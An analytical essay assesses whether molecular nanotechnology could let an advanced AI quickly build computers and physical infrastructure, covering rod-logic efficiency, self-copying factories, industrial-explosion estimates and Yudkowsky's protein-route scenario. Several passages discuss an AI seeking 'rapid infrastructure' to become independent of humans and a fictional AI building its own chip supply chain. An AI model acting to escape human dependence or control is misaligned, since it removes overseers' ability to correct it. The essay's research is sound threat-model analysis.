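The last two rows give figures for single gates, and a useful operation takes hundreds or thousands of them. These figures also cover friction in the moving parts but leave out the clock that drives everything.

The friction figure for the joints comes from simulation because, as *Evaluating the Friction of Rotary Joints in Molecular Machines* (2017) explains, nobody can yet make such machines and measure them. The friction is also so low that a direct simulation would have to run for a very long time to detect it. Merkle and colleagues add that joints packed close together might disturb one another and lose more energy, and that attaching links to a joint could also change its drag. Jones had already complained that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* were too low, so the figures in the bottom two rows deserve the least trust.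 But a lock could lose a thousand times more energy than predicted and still be well under Landauer's limit.

Reversible computing doesn't depend on molecular manufacturing, either. In his 1989 message, Merkle pointed to a superconducting device proposed by the physicist K. K. Likharev, which would lose only 10^-24 joules in each one-nanosecond operation at 4 kelvin. Even a perfect refrigerator would use 74 times that much energy to remove the heat, but the total would still be far below the room-temperature limit.

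### Efficiency, density and speed

Proponents often combine several kinds of improvement in a single claim. The Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, for example, quotes John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk, predicting molecular devices "one thousand times faster, more energy-efficient, and cheaper" than existing ones. Gains in speed, energy efficiency and cost have different causes, and designers often have to give up some of one to get another.

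The links-and-joints design by Merkle and colleagues is more efficient than Drexler's rod logic, but bulkier. The piece of a gate they modelled contains 120,695 atoms and takes up about 6,000 cubic nanometres, while a rod-logic gate takes up 16. Their design is also slower at the clock speed for which they quote its friction, which is a tenth of the rod processor's.

The most striking theoretical gain is in density, but heat makes most of it unusable. Rod processors packed solid would give off about 10^12 watts per cubic metre, so a sugar cube of them would produce a megawatt, as much as several hundred electric kettles. Drexler proposed cooling such machines with a fluid flowing through branching channels, and Freitas says the fluid would move at nearly the speed of sound. Omohundro instead spreads one cubic millimetre of processors through the sugar cube. This reduces the heat to about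 a watt per cubic millimetre, close to what the silicon in an H100 gives off. At the same heat per unit of volume, the density advantage over the H100 falls to 12,000-fold, which is the gain in efficiency.

Packing processors densely could also save power. In the links-and-joints design, friction rises in proportion to speed, so halving the speed halves the energy per operation. Twice as many processors at half the speed would do the same total work on half the power. If processors were tiny and almost free, an owner could keep adding them and slowing them down. This would suit jobs that split into many parts, but it would slow any single chain of thought.

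Mechanical computers do worst on serial speed, which is how fast a machine can do steps that depend on one another. Their clock speed of about a gigahertz is slower than an ordinary laptop's. Freitas explains that atoms are thousands of times heavier than electrons, so a mechanical switch will almost certainly be slower than an electronic one. He puts the fastest mechanical switching at about 50 picoseconds and thinks electronic devices could be a thousand to ten thousand times faster. Nanowerk (2007), a nanotechnology news site, made a similar point about a proposed computer with tiny moving electrical parts, which would also run at about a gigahertz. It expected the computer to be used in cars and toys, but not to compete with ordinary chips where speed mattered.

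### Thinking a million times faster

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler estimated that brain-like machines could think about a million times faster than brains. At that rate, a year of thought would take 32 seconds. He based the estimate on the speed of electronics. Electronic signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals, which reach about 100 metres a second, and electronic switches are at least a million times faster than synapses, the junctions between nerve cells.

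The claim is about serial speed, so the rod computer's efficiency does not establish it. Mechanical signals in diamond travel at about 10,000 metres a second, only a hundred times faster than signals in the fastest nerves. A mechanical brain could gain more speed by being smaller, because its signals would travel shorter distances, but it would also have to stay cool.

A rough calculation can start from Yudkowsky's 1996 figure of 10^17 operations a second for the brain, which could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. Rod processors could match that on 6 watts, less than the 20 or so that a real brain uses. Running a million times faster would take 10^14 processors and 6 megawatts. At the heat density of Omohundro's sugar cube, the machine would occupy about six litres, roughly four times the volume of a human brain. A mechanical signal would cross it in 18 microseconds, while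 a fast nerve signal takes a millisecond or more to cross a brain. That is about a hundred times faster, so any thought that depended on signals between distant parts of the machine would fall far short of a millionfold speed-up. Electronic signals would cross in about two nanoseconds, which would bring the speed-up close to the one Drexler claimed.

Clock speed is another obstacle. A synapse acts in about a thousandth of a second, so in a brain running a million times faster, each synapse would have to act in about a nanosecond. A gigahertz processor can execute one instruction in that time, which is probably not enough to imitate a synapse.

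The millionfold figure is therefore a reasonable guess at what very good electronics might allow, if someone also knew how to build a brain-like machine. Molecular manufacturing could help by making such electronics small and efficient. But the detailed calculations in *Nanosystems* are for a different machine, and they don't support the figure.

### Memory and errors

The rod processor's 60 nanowatts cover very little memory. Current AI models consist of billions or trillions of numbers, and a chip has to read many of them for each word or part of a word it produces. Freitas estimates that arrays of register rods could hold about 10^7 bits per cubic micrometre, so a trillion 8-bit numbers would fit in a cube a tenth of a millimetre wide. Moving the numbers would be harder than storing them, because a mechanical signal takes a microsecond to travel one centimetre, and a gigahertz processor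 runs through a thousand clock cycles in that time. A practical machine would probably send its long-distance signals by wire or light, which would take energy beyond Drexler's figure.

Even rare errors matter because the processors perform so many operations. A processor with a million gates, each working a billion times a second, performs 10^15 gate operations a second, so a failure rate of one in 10^15 would give it an average of one error every second. A kilowatt of processors would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 gate operations a second. If a gate fails when heat pushes a rod past a knob, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the energy needed to push the rod past. Keeping the whole machine to about one error a second would then take an energy barrier of about 58 k_B T, or 1.5 electronvolts. A solid knob could plausibly provide this, since it is less than a third of the strength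 of a strong chemical bond.

Getting every rod to the right place on time is harder. The mechanism that drives the rods also vibrates with heat, and a designer can't hold the rods still just by adding damping, because more friction brings larger random thermal forces. Larger, slower parts would be more reliable but would lose some of the advantage over electronics. Radiation could also knock atoms out of place and jam a rod, so a large machine would need spare parts and error correction, as large conventional computers do.

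### How far ordinary chips could go

Drexler's design has changed little since 1992, while ordinary chips have become far more efficient. Freitas wrote that a typical desktop computer did about 10^8 operations a second in 1998. If it drew 100 watts, each operation took a millionth of a joule, and the rod processor would have been more than ten billion times as efficient. It would be only about 12,000 times as efficient as an H100. Chipmakers have therefore narrowed the gap by a factor of about a million without molecular manufacturing, although part of that gain comes from designing chips specifically for the arithmetic that AI needs.

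Walker warned in the early 1990s that existing electronics might be less than ten years from "hitting the wall". He was partly right. Clock speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz in the mid-2000s, largely because of heat, and most gains since then have come from doing more operations at once and using less energy on each.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that chip technology could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, and by about six in total if it approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. They add that reversible computing could conceivably go further. An H100 operation uses about 250 million times the energy of Landauer's limit, a gap of more than eight orders of magnitude. This is compatible with their estimate of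 six if a useful operation has to erase a few hundred bits, which is reasonable for multiplying 16-bit numbers.

Rod logic, at roughly 10,000 times better than an H100, falls between their two estimates. If ordinary chips improve another hundredfold, Drexler's processor would be only about a hundred times better than they are. That would still be very valuable to anyone running an AI, but it is far smaller than the ten-billion-fold lead of 1998. Reversible machines could restore a much larger lead if their friction is anywhere near as low as the simulations suggest.

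## Whether matter could be changed as fast as software

An AI gains nothing from a better processor design until someone builds the processor. According to premise 3, molecular manufacturing would almost remove this wait, so that people or machines could redesign matter nearly as fast as they now rewrite programs. The premise holds up well for small products that a machine can test in seconds. For large or long-lived products, faster assembly would not remove the delays of testing them and finding enough energy and raw material.

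### Design, build, test and copy

Engineers design a product, build a first version, test it and then make copies. They usually repeat the first three steps several times, because tests reveal mistakes. Very roughly, the steps take this long:

| Step | Program | Chip | Spacecraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Hours to years | One to three years | Several years |
| Build the first one | Seconds to hours | Months | Years |
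| Test | Minutes to months | Months | Months to years |
| Copy | Seconds | Months, but thousands at once | Months to years each |

Software can be changed quickly mainly because building and copying it take almost no time. In July 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, reported that 535,496 lines of its code had been ported (rewritten to work in a new setting) in 11 days. Porting is easier than inventing a program, because the old version shows what the new one has to do. But Davidson and colleagues point out that a chip factory takes years to build, even when the company copies a design it already has.

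Speeding up one step of a development cycle has a limited effect because the other steps still take just as long. Suppose a chip takes a year to design, six months to build and six months to test. If molecular manufacturing cut the building to one day, the whole cycle would still take about 18 months. If an AI also cut the design work to one day, the six months of testing would remain, and the cycle would be only about four times as fast as it was originally.

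### Matter as software

*Unbounding the Future* (1991), a popular book by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, makes the classic argument for premise 3. Chapter 7, which the Foresight Institute has put online, contrasts spaceflight, where trying a new idea can take decades, with software, where it can take minutes. After engineers froze the Space Shuttle's design, personal computer software appeared and went through several commercial generations.

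The book predicted that nanotechnology would be more like software. Even with the first molecular machines, a chemical step would take seconds or less and building a complex molecular object would take hours, so people could try ideas "almost as fast as they can be designed". Later assemblers would need only a millionth of a second per step.

Drexler's rod processor, a mechanical computer 400 nanometres wide, would contain about 10^10 atoms if it were solid diamond. One arm placing an atom every second would take more than 300 years to build it. At a million atoms a second, the same arm would finish in about three hours. The researchers at CBN Nano Technologies took an image after every approach to the surface, so they worked near the slower of these speeds or below it.

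Cost matters too. Many people have written useful programs on a hobby budget, which could not pay for a Moon rocket. According to the book, there is no economic reason why nanomachines should not eventually be as cheap to try as software. *Integrated nanosystems for directed assembly of diverse atomically precise building blocks* (Drexler, 2015) still listed fast experimental cycles among the main reasons to develop programmable positioning.

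Before 2000, James Ellenbogen of the research organisation MITRE predicted in *Matter As Software* that people would "read" and "write" computer components at will, and make them locally on demand, much as they download a program onto a disk. He also expected engineers to put tiny reprogrammable circuits into microscopic moving units, so that a program could control a material's form and properties.

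A component whose design has been downloaded still has to be built atom by atom. A material made of movable units could change without new manufacturing. *Unbounding the Future* describes a wall paint made of tiny machines with wheels and sticky pads. Someone draws a line around the area to be covered, and the machines roll over one another until they reach the line. Such a material could change quickly, but only into arrangements its units allow. Engineers already use a version of this idea in chips called field-programmable gate arrays, whose connections a user can change in well under a second. These chips are usually slower and less efficient than chips designed for one job.

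Copying an object takes new atoms and the energy to join them, whereas copying software only rearranges existing memory. Describing an object atom by atom would also take too much data. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, and a file with just one bit for each would be far larger than all the data people now store. Designers would have to reuse the same parts many times, as chip designers do.

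### A factory that copies itself in an hour

Copying quickly is different from inventing quickly. Some bacteria copy themselves in twenty minutes, yet bacteria have kept much the same basic machinery for billions of years. The hypothesis requires both, because an AI would need to copy quickly to get more computers and invent quickly to get better ones.

A molecular assembler could build improved versions of itself. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle quote an argument that the first assembler could be crude, as long as its products could improve the manufacturing system. A chip factory can't do this directly, because it makes chips and not the machines that make them.

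Drexler's best-known example is a desktop factory. As Omohundro described it in 2007, it would weigh about a kilogram, run on acetone and air, and make a kilogram of products an hour for about a dollar. It could therefore copy itself in about an hour, but only if it could make all its own parts, as Freitas and Merkle note in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

No single arm could work fast enough. Placing a kilogram of carbon an hour would take about 1.4 × 10^16 arms, each placing a million atoms a second. Freitas and Merkle say that thousands of arms could fit in a cubic micrometre, so the whole set would fill about a tablespoon. Small machines can copy themselves quickly because they contain so few atoms. An arm of that size has fewer than 200 million, so it could place its own weight in atoms in about three minutes.

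The factory would join small parts into larger ones in ten stages, a method called convergent assembly. Machinery like tiny conveyor belts, which Drexler calls mills, would first make molecules into blocks about a micrometre wide. Robot arms would then join these into bigger blocks, with larger and slower machines at each stage. Drexler used mills for most of the chemistry because they waste less energy than arms. Freitas estimates that working arms would give off about a billion watts per cubic metre, so a tablespoon of them would give off 14 kilowatts, as much as several electric kettles.

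If every copy also copied itself each hour, the number of factories would double hourly, and one factory would become about a billion in 30 hours, weighing a billion kilograms in total. Large products would then be quick to make too. Semiconductor Digest's *Making sense of the molecular machine shop* claims that molecular manufacturing would let a company build a revised aircraft in a day or two. Drexler's figures allow this. One factory would take more than four years to make a 40-tonne airliner, but after 11 hours of doubling, 2,048 factories could make 40 tonnes of parts in another 20 hours.

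### What would stop the doubling

Omohundro said that the factory "uses" about 1.3 kilowatts, but the figure is almost certainly the heat it gives off. Drexler titled the relevant part of *Nanosystems* "Energy output and dissipation". According to Freitas, turning feedstock into a kilogram of product releases 17 megajoules. About 1.7 of these have to leave as heat because the product is more orderly than the feedstock, and the machinery loses another 3. At one kilogram an hour, those 4.7 megajoules amount to 1.3 kilowatts. The factory could supply the remaining 12 megajoules or so as useful power.

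The factory would get its energy by burning the hydrogen in the acetone with oxygen from the air and keeping the carbon, so it would need no separate power supply. For each kilogram of diamond, it would take in about 1.6 kilograms of acetone and 0.9 kilograms of oxygen, and give off 1.5 kilograms of water.

A billion factories would give off 1.3 terawatts of heat, about a third of the world's average electricity use. If they stood one to a square metre, they would cover 1,000 square kilometres and heat the ground more strongly than the midday sun. They would also need about 1.6 million tonnes of acetone an hour, and would use up the world's annual production of several million tonnes in a few hours.

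*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, by Chris Phoenix, describes a simpler factory that would run much hotter. A defender of the design, quoted by the blogger selenite0, put its power use at about 200 kilowatts. A billion such factories would need 200 terawatts, roughly ten times humanity's current power use.

Carbon dioxide is a far more plentiful source of carbon than acetone, but it holds no useful fuel energy. Making a kilogram of diamond from it takes at least 33 megajoules, so a one-kilogram factory that copied itself every hour would need 9 kilowatts. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, suppose that robots could use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, or about 10^16 watts. Even with perfect efficiency, that would support only about a trillion such factories, a number that hourly doubling would reach in 40 hours, starting from one factory. After that, they could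 still add a trillion kilograms an hour, but the total would no longer double every hour.

The doubling would slow much earlier, because the factories would have to build the solar collectors too. Suppose a thin collecting film weighs 100 grams per square metre and supplies 50 watts, averaged over day and night. Making a square metre of it from carbon dioxide takes at least 3.3 megajoules, which the film would need at least 18 hours to collect. So a solar-powered factory could not double every hour unless its film was many times thinner.

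Better motors would not remove these limits. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *More energy*, Drexler calculates that a cubic metre of his molecular motors could handle more than 10^15 watts, about a hundredth of the sunlight Earth intercepts. He adds that presumably nobody could cool that volume well enough to keep the motors running.

### Bacteria, fruit flies and rats

Living things show that fast self-copying is possible, but that food supply limits it. If a bacterium and its descendants kept doubling every twenty minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in about two days. Real bacteria run out of food long before that. In a colony on a dish, most growth soon happens at the edge, where food remains. Self-copying factories would face the same problem unless someone kept moving feedstock in and new factories out.

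Bacteria also need about as much energy per kilogram as Drexler's factory. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a bacterium may use glucose containing 48 megajoules for each kilogram of new cells. The acetone in Drexler's design contains about 50 megajoules for each kilogram of product, although most of that energy stays in the diamond. The same book cites a far lower figure from *Nanosystems*, about 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, for mills that would recover nearly all the energy they use, but nobody has built such a mill to test the figure.

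Davidson and Hadshar doubt that bacteria are a good guide, because they may be too simple to build the complex machines of a modern economy. They look instead for the fastest-growing animals with brains. A fruit fly takes about a week to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, so a population could in theory double in about a day. This assumes that nearly every egg survives and that food never runs short. Flies are also weak, and an AI couldn't send one arbitrary instructions, because there is no "fruit-fly-readable code". Rats are a more cautious comparison, and in good conditions a rat population doubles in about six weeks.

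Even the comparison with rats may be too optimistic. A rat can grow from ordinary food because its cells already contain all the machinery they need, which evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce. No animal makes anything like a computer chip, which requires a long chain of purified materials and specialised tools. Biology is good evidence that a complicated physical system can copy itself within weeks, but much weaker evidence that an industrial economy can.

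### The industrial explosion

In what they describe as a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar focus mainly on a slower process that could begin with ordinary machines. They call it an "industrial explosion", meaning rapid growth in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to start after an intelligence explosion and to go more slowly at first.

Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. They guess that this could bring a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold, through better workers, better-run firms and people moving from office jobs to manual ones. Robots then replace the human workers. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that full automation could shorten this to about a year.

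Two calculations support that figure. American manufacturers own equipment and buildings worth about twice the value they add each year, which suggests a doubling time of two years, or perhaps one year with much better management. The second calculation starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories for the extra robots lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, and cheaper AI labour shortens it to about a year.

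Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar result from much more detailed data, using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He finds that a fully automated economy using the methods of 2017 could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. Starting from today's economy would take longer, with electricity generation needing about four years for its first doubling. Binder assumes no new technology, so this growth comes from fast copying without invention. An EA Forum note introducing Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, objects that such analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

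Growth could speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from past falls in the cost of other products that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If each doubling of the growth rate took three doublings of the number of robots, the time needed to double the number of robots would fall from a year to under a week in five or six years. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software, partly because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, while twice as many researchers may not make twice as many discoveries.

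Nanotechnology is the third stage Davidson and Hadshar describe, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small machines have more surface for their size, so they can take in material faster. Davidson and Hadshar think days or weeks is a reasonable limit for the doubling time, based mostly on the animals. When they extend the cost trends across a billionfold increase in the number of robots, their middle estimate is a doubling time of a few hours, and their most aggressive is less than a second. No factory could gather its materials in less than a second, so the most aggressive estimate mainly shows that the trends can't continue that far.

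Even the one-year figure would transform the economy, but it is much slower than an 11-day port. On these estimates, ordinary robots would not make premise 3 true, so premise 3 depends on the third stage and therefore on premise 1.

### Testing what the factory makes

The strongest objection to premise 3 is that fast assembly doesn't make testing fast. An aircraft that a nanofactory built in a day would still need test flights. Davidson and colleagues make a related point about chips, which is that an AI can check much of its software work automatically, but hardware experiments have to take place in the physical world. Even in software, where programmers have long been able to build a new version in minutes, large programs still take years to finish because people have to find the mistakes and decide what to change.

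Running many tests at once can make testing much faster. Drexler claimed in 1991 that assemblers could keep errors to one step in a trillion. A tester who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so checking Drexler's claim would take about three trillion steps without an error. One arm working at a million steps a second would need 35 days, but a million arms would need three seconds, so the test is easy if the factory can make the arms cheaply.

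Some faults take time to appear, so running a million machines for a week will reveal rare early faults but not one that begins in the tenth year. Engineers often speed up such tests with extra heat or load, but they then need to know how these affect the fault. Tiny machines would shorten tests for some kinds of wear because they move so quickly. A rod in Drexler's processor would slide a billion times in one second, more often than a typical car engine turns in its lifetime. Damage from background radiation or slow leaks would not build up any faster.

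Simulation could rule out many bad designs before anyone builds them. *Unbounding the Future* suggested that the main bottleneck might be a shortage of people who know both chemistry and mechanical design. It predicted that engineers would learn the chemical rules by tinkering with simulated molecular machines. It also acknowledged that some technologies are clearly feasible "yet dauntingly complex". Some questions still need an experiment, such as whether CBN's tool would release its carbon.

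Computers are among the easiest products to test, which helps the hypothesis. A new processor can run a billion instructions in a second, and another computer can check the answers. If a factory could already perform every reaction it needed, an AI might well design, build and test a new arrangement of familiar parts within a day. A design that needed a new reaction would take much longer, because someone would first have to develop and test a tool for it, as CBN's researchers did for removing silicon.

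## Whether an advanced AI could develop nanotechnology quickly

An advanced AI could plausibly cut the development of molecular nanotechnology from many decades to several years, but little evidence supports the forecast of about a week that made premise 4 well known. AI systems already design proteins that work in the laboratory, which is the first step on one route to molecular machines. The later steps involve chemistry that nobody has tried, and an AI would have to wait for experimental results.

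### The protein route

The usual version of premise 4 starts with proteins, because laboratories already make them to order. A protein is a chain of amino acids. The order of the amino acids determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Someone who could predict the shape from the order could therefore design a protein on a computer, send the sequence to a laboratory and receive the finished molecule.

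In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky imagined an AI using existing laboratories to make proteins that assemble themselves into a very simple molecular machine. That machine would build a better one, and after a few more stages the AI would have molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky thought this might take about a week from the time the AI could predict how proteins fold, though he said he had only imagined the scenario.

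He chose nanotechnology because it would give the AI what he called "rapid infrastructure", meaning tools that act on the physical world about as fast as the AI thinks. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience a week as about 19,000 years. Human couriers and technicians would be extremely slow by comparison, so the AI would try to stop depending on them. If one way of doing that were blocked, it could look for another, much as a hacker combines several small weaknesses to take over a computer.

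Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that a fast mind could develop nanotechnology quickly from very little data. Humanity, in a world where Einsteins are common, receives a picture of about four million bits from another universe every ten years. Physicists work out most of the other universe's laws from the first few pictures. The senders are slow and not very bright. Humans eventually get onto the senders' computer network, learn how their equivalent of proteins folds, and get the senders' laboratories to make the first of three stages of nanomachines. The whole operation takes three of the senders' days, which is half a billion years for the humans.

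Those figures make the humans about 60 billion times faster than the senders, or 60,000 times the speed advantage that Yudkowsky gave the AI in his chapter. The story illustrates well what a civilisation might do with almost unlimited time to think, but it doesn't help much in estimating how little time would be enough.

### How the argument has changed

Yudkowsky was much more confident in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay listing reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster. He wrote that a powerful enough mind with a reasonable connection to the outside world "will not find it difficult" to become independent of human infrastructure. He called the protein route a "lower-bound model" because he expected a smarter mind to find something at least as good.

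By 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky was relying less on nanotechnology in his argument. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives their "best guess" that a superintelligence could develop Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, because the problem mostly requires thinking and testing would not have to take very long. They add that the book's argument doesn't depend on this guess, and the book's takeover scenario doesn't use atomically precise manufacturing. They also use a smaller speed advantage, saying that on existing hardware a superintelligence could probably think at least 10,000 times faster than people.

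So a reader can reject the protein route and still accept the rest of their case about the dangers of AI. But the hypothesis about self-improving AI and nanotechnology fails if the testing phase turns out to be long.

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a fictional version of the whole sequence in *Tinker*, a short story that Asimov Press published in April 2024. An AI has to improve computer chips and decides that it can't compete with existing chip factories, so it designs bacteria that build circuits from proteins and carbon nanotubes. It first trains a neural network to imitate a slow molecular simulation about a hundred times faster, then checks each step of its design hundreds of times in simulation. Even so, it needs weeks of laboratory work and hundreds of attempts before the chips are useful. Improving the supply chain takes longest of all, and the AI still has to order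 custom wafers and purified water from outside suppliers. The finished chips are slightly less powerful than the best conventional ones but use less than half the electricity and cost far less to make.

### How many experiments must wait for earlier ones

Nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that an AI could skip many of the experiments people would do but would still need some. They disagree about how many. The total matters less than the number of rounds, because an AI can't plan the next round of experiments until it has seen the results of earlier ones.

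In the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which took place mostly on a blog they shared, Yudkowsky assumed that custom proteins would arrive 72 hours after the AI ordered them. If every round took three days, the waiting alone would come to:

| Rounds, one after another | Waiting time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15 days |
| 100 | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 8 years |

A laboratory could run ten thousand experiments at once, but neither that nor faster thinking would change these times. To a mind 10,000 times faster than a person's, a three-day delivery would feel like 82 years. The AI could use that time to study its previous results, but it would still have to wait for new ones.

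Yudkowsky's one-week scenario therefore requires almost every stage to work the first time. Its plausibility depends mainly on whether an AI could achieve that through thought and simulation, in chemistry that nobody has explored.

### The case for a short testing phase

Human scientists use their data very inefficiently. A yes-or-no result supplies at most one bit of information, which on average can rule out no more than half of the remaining possibilities. Halving a million possibilities twenty times leaves about one, so twenty perfectly chosen tests could in theory find the only working design among a million. Testing the designs one by one would take about half a million tests on average. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near the theoretical limit, which leaves a lot of room for a better mind to learn the same things from fewer experiments.

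An AI could also change how it experiments. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another part of the supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, lists several ways. An AI might replace a test with a simulation, as some AIs already do when they learn to control robots. It might think of a faster test that is just as reliable, or run many unreliable tests in parallel and combine the results. It could mix several experiments into one and untangle the data afterwards, which would make sense if analysis were easy for it and waiting were a serious drawback. It could also build equipment that runs the experiments faster.

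Yudkowsky and Soares also offer an explanation for why, if proteins can build better machines than themselves, evolution never used them to do so. Proteins already help to make materials much stronger than themselves, such as bone and wood. But evolution adds one small change at a time, and each change has to be useful by itself or it will probably disappear. Suppose a device needs five new genes, each of which one animal in ten already carries. Only one animal in 100,000 will have all five, so evolution can hardly select for the combination. A molecular arm that can place atoms is useless until it is complete, but an engineer can design all its parts together. This limit on evolution is a good reason to think that nature has left useful machines undiscovered, though it doesn't help much in estimating how many experiments an engineer would need to find them.

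Finally, an AI would need only one design to work, even if a thousand others failed. This argument is strong if the designs fail for unrelated reasons, but weaker if they all depend on the same kind of chemistry, because one gap in the AI's knowledge could then make them all fail.

### The case for a long one

A small amount of data can be consistent with a huge number of theories. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. titotal, the computational physicist who criticised "diamondoid" nanotechnology, replied at length in 2023. At the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by about one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. A superintelligence might think of general relativity, but the video would give it no reason to prefer that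 theory over countless others. Yudkowsky claims only that it would be one hypothesis under consideration, but an engineer has to know which hypothesis is right, because a machine designed around the wrong one probably won't work.

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, titotal argues that nanotechnology would take a great deal of trial and error even for a very capable AI, in large part because chemical reactions are hard to simulate accurately. Physicists know the equations that govern electrons, but solving them exactly takes far too much computing power for all but the smallest molecules. The computing power needed for the most trusted approximate method grows roughly as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the work by about 128. Faster methods are often wrong by 0.1 electronvolts or more. An error of 0.1 electronvolts in a reaction's energy barrier makes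 its predicted speed at room temperature wrong by a factor of about fifty.

CBN's researchers ran into this problem with their carbon-placing tool, and only an experiment could show whether it would release its carbon.

Defenders of the short testing phase reply that a method's poor scaling doesn't prove that the problem is hard. In theory, finding a protein's lowest-energy shape can also take an impossibly long time, yet a neural network learned to predict the shapes of most natural proteins. Researchers now train similar networks on the results of quantum calculations, and in 2025 Meta released a set of more than 100 million such calculations for this purpose. These networks are very fast, but they reproduce the errors in the calculations they are trained on. More accurate training data would have to come from slower quantum methods or from experiments.

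Robin Hanson, the economist on the other side of the 2008 debate, doubted that a single AI could get far ahead of everyone else. He thought that most progress comes from a very large number of small, practical discoveries spread across many people and firms, and only a little from deep insights. One project would therefore lack most of those discoveries, however well its AI reasoned. He also urged people to test abstract theories on familiar cases before trusting them on unfamiliar ones. Hanson's first point is somewhat weaker now, because current AI models learn from much of what people have written down. But plenty of laboratory knowledge is not written down, such as how to keep a microscope tip sharp while working on diamond, and nobody yet knows everything needed to build a nanofactory.

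In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses the economic idea of marginal returns to ask how much a little more intelligence helps when other things are in short supply. He names several limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Some questions lack data, which more thought can't supply. Some systems are chaotic, so even a superb mind could predict them only slightly further ahead than a person can. Laws and human habits also slow progress. Amodei expects a clever AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by inventing better experiments.

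He still thinks that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, a tenfold speed-up. Applying that factor to titotal's guess of at least 60 years for Drexler's kind of nanotechnology gives at least six years. Both numbers are rough, and biology may be a poor guide because it involves waiting for living things to grow. But six years is a more reasonable starting point than one week, which would need a speed-up of more than 3,000 times.

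### What AlphaFold solved

Protein folding is the part of Yudkowsky's scenario that people can now check. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in a long-running contest to predict protein shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with experimental results. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who pioneered the design of new proteins.

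No one has developed molecular nanotechnology in the years since AlphaFold. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's scenario, because AlphaFold is a specialised program and he was describing a mind far beyond human ability. But it suggests that predicting how proteins fold was a smaller part of the problem than his scenario made it seem.

AlphaFold is also the best example so far of computation replacing laboratory work. Measuring one protein's shape can take months or years, and by 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured since the 1970s. Nobody has a comparable collection for mechanosynthesis. CBN's two papers report hundreds of attempts at a handful of reactions. To repeat AlphaFold's success with stiff machines, an AI would first have to gather the data or calculate it from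 physics.

A predicted shape also leaves out much of what a machine designer needs to know. AlphaFold usually gives a single shape, but many proteins work by moving between several shapes, and some have no fixed shape at all. AlphaFold is also poor at predicting what a single change to the sequence will do. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental data in 2023 and concluded that the predictions are valuable hypotheses that speed up experiments but do not replace them.

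Predictions become less reliable still when a protein has to work inside a cell. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* gives the example of moving a gene from the plant *Arabidopsis* into the bacterium *E. coli*, where nobody can reliably predict whether the bacterium will make a working protein. More than a hundred scientists are trying to build a "virtual cell" that could answer such questions, but they will need many more experiments.

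### Designed proteins and automated laboratories

Designing a protein reverses the prediction problem, because the designer starts with a job and looks for a sequence that will do it. Researchers have made the most progress with binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target. In older work, they often had to test tens of thousands of designs per target, and fewer than 1% succeeded. Success rates rose quickly with RFdiffusion from Baker's group, AlphaProteo from Google DeepMind, BindCraft from a team based largely at the Swiss university EPFL, and Chai-2 from the company Chai Discovery.

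| System | Year | Reported success in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| RFdiffusion | 2023 | 19% of designs, across five targets |
| AlphaProteo | 2024 | 9% to 88% of designs on seven targets; none on an eighth |
| BindCraft | 2025 | 10% to 100% of designs, depending on the target |
| Chai-2 | 2025 | 16% of antibody designs; at least one success on half of 52 targets |

These figures aren't directly comparable because the teams chose different targets and standards for success. The developers also reported their own results. Still, testing a few dozen designs now often achieves what once required testing tens of thousands, which supports the view that better design can replace experiments.

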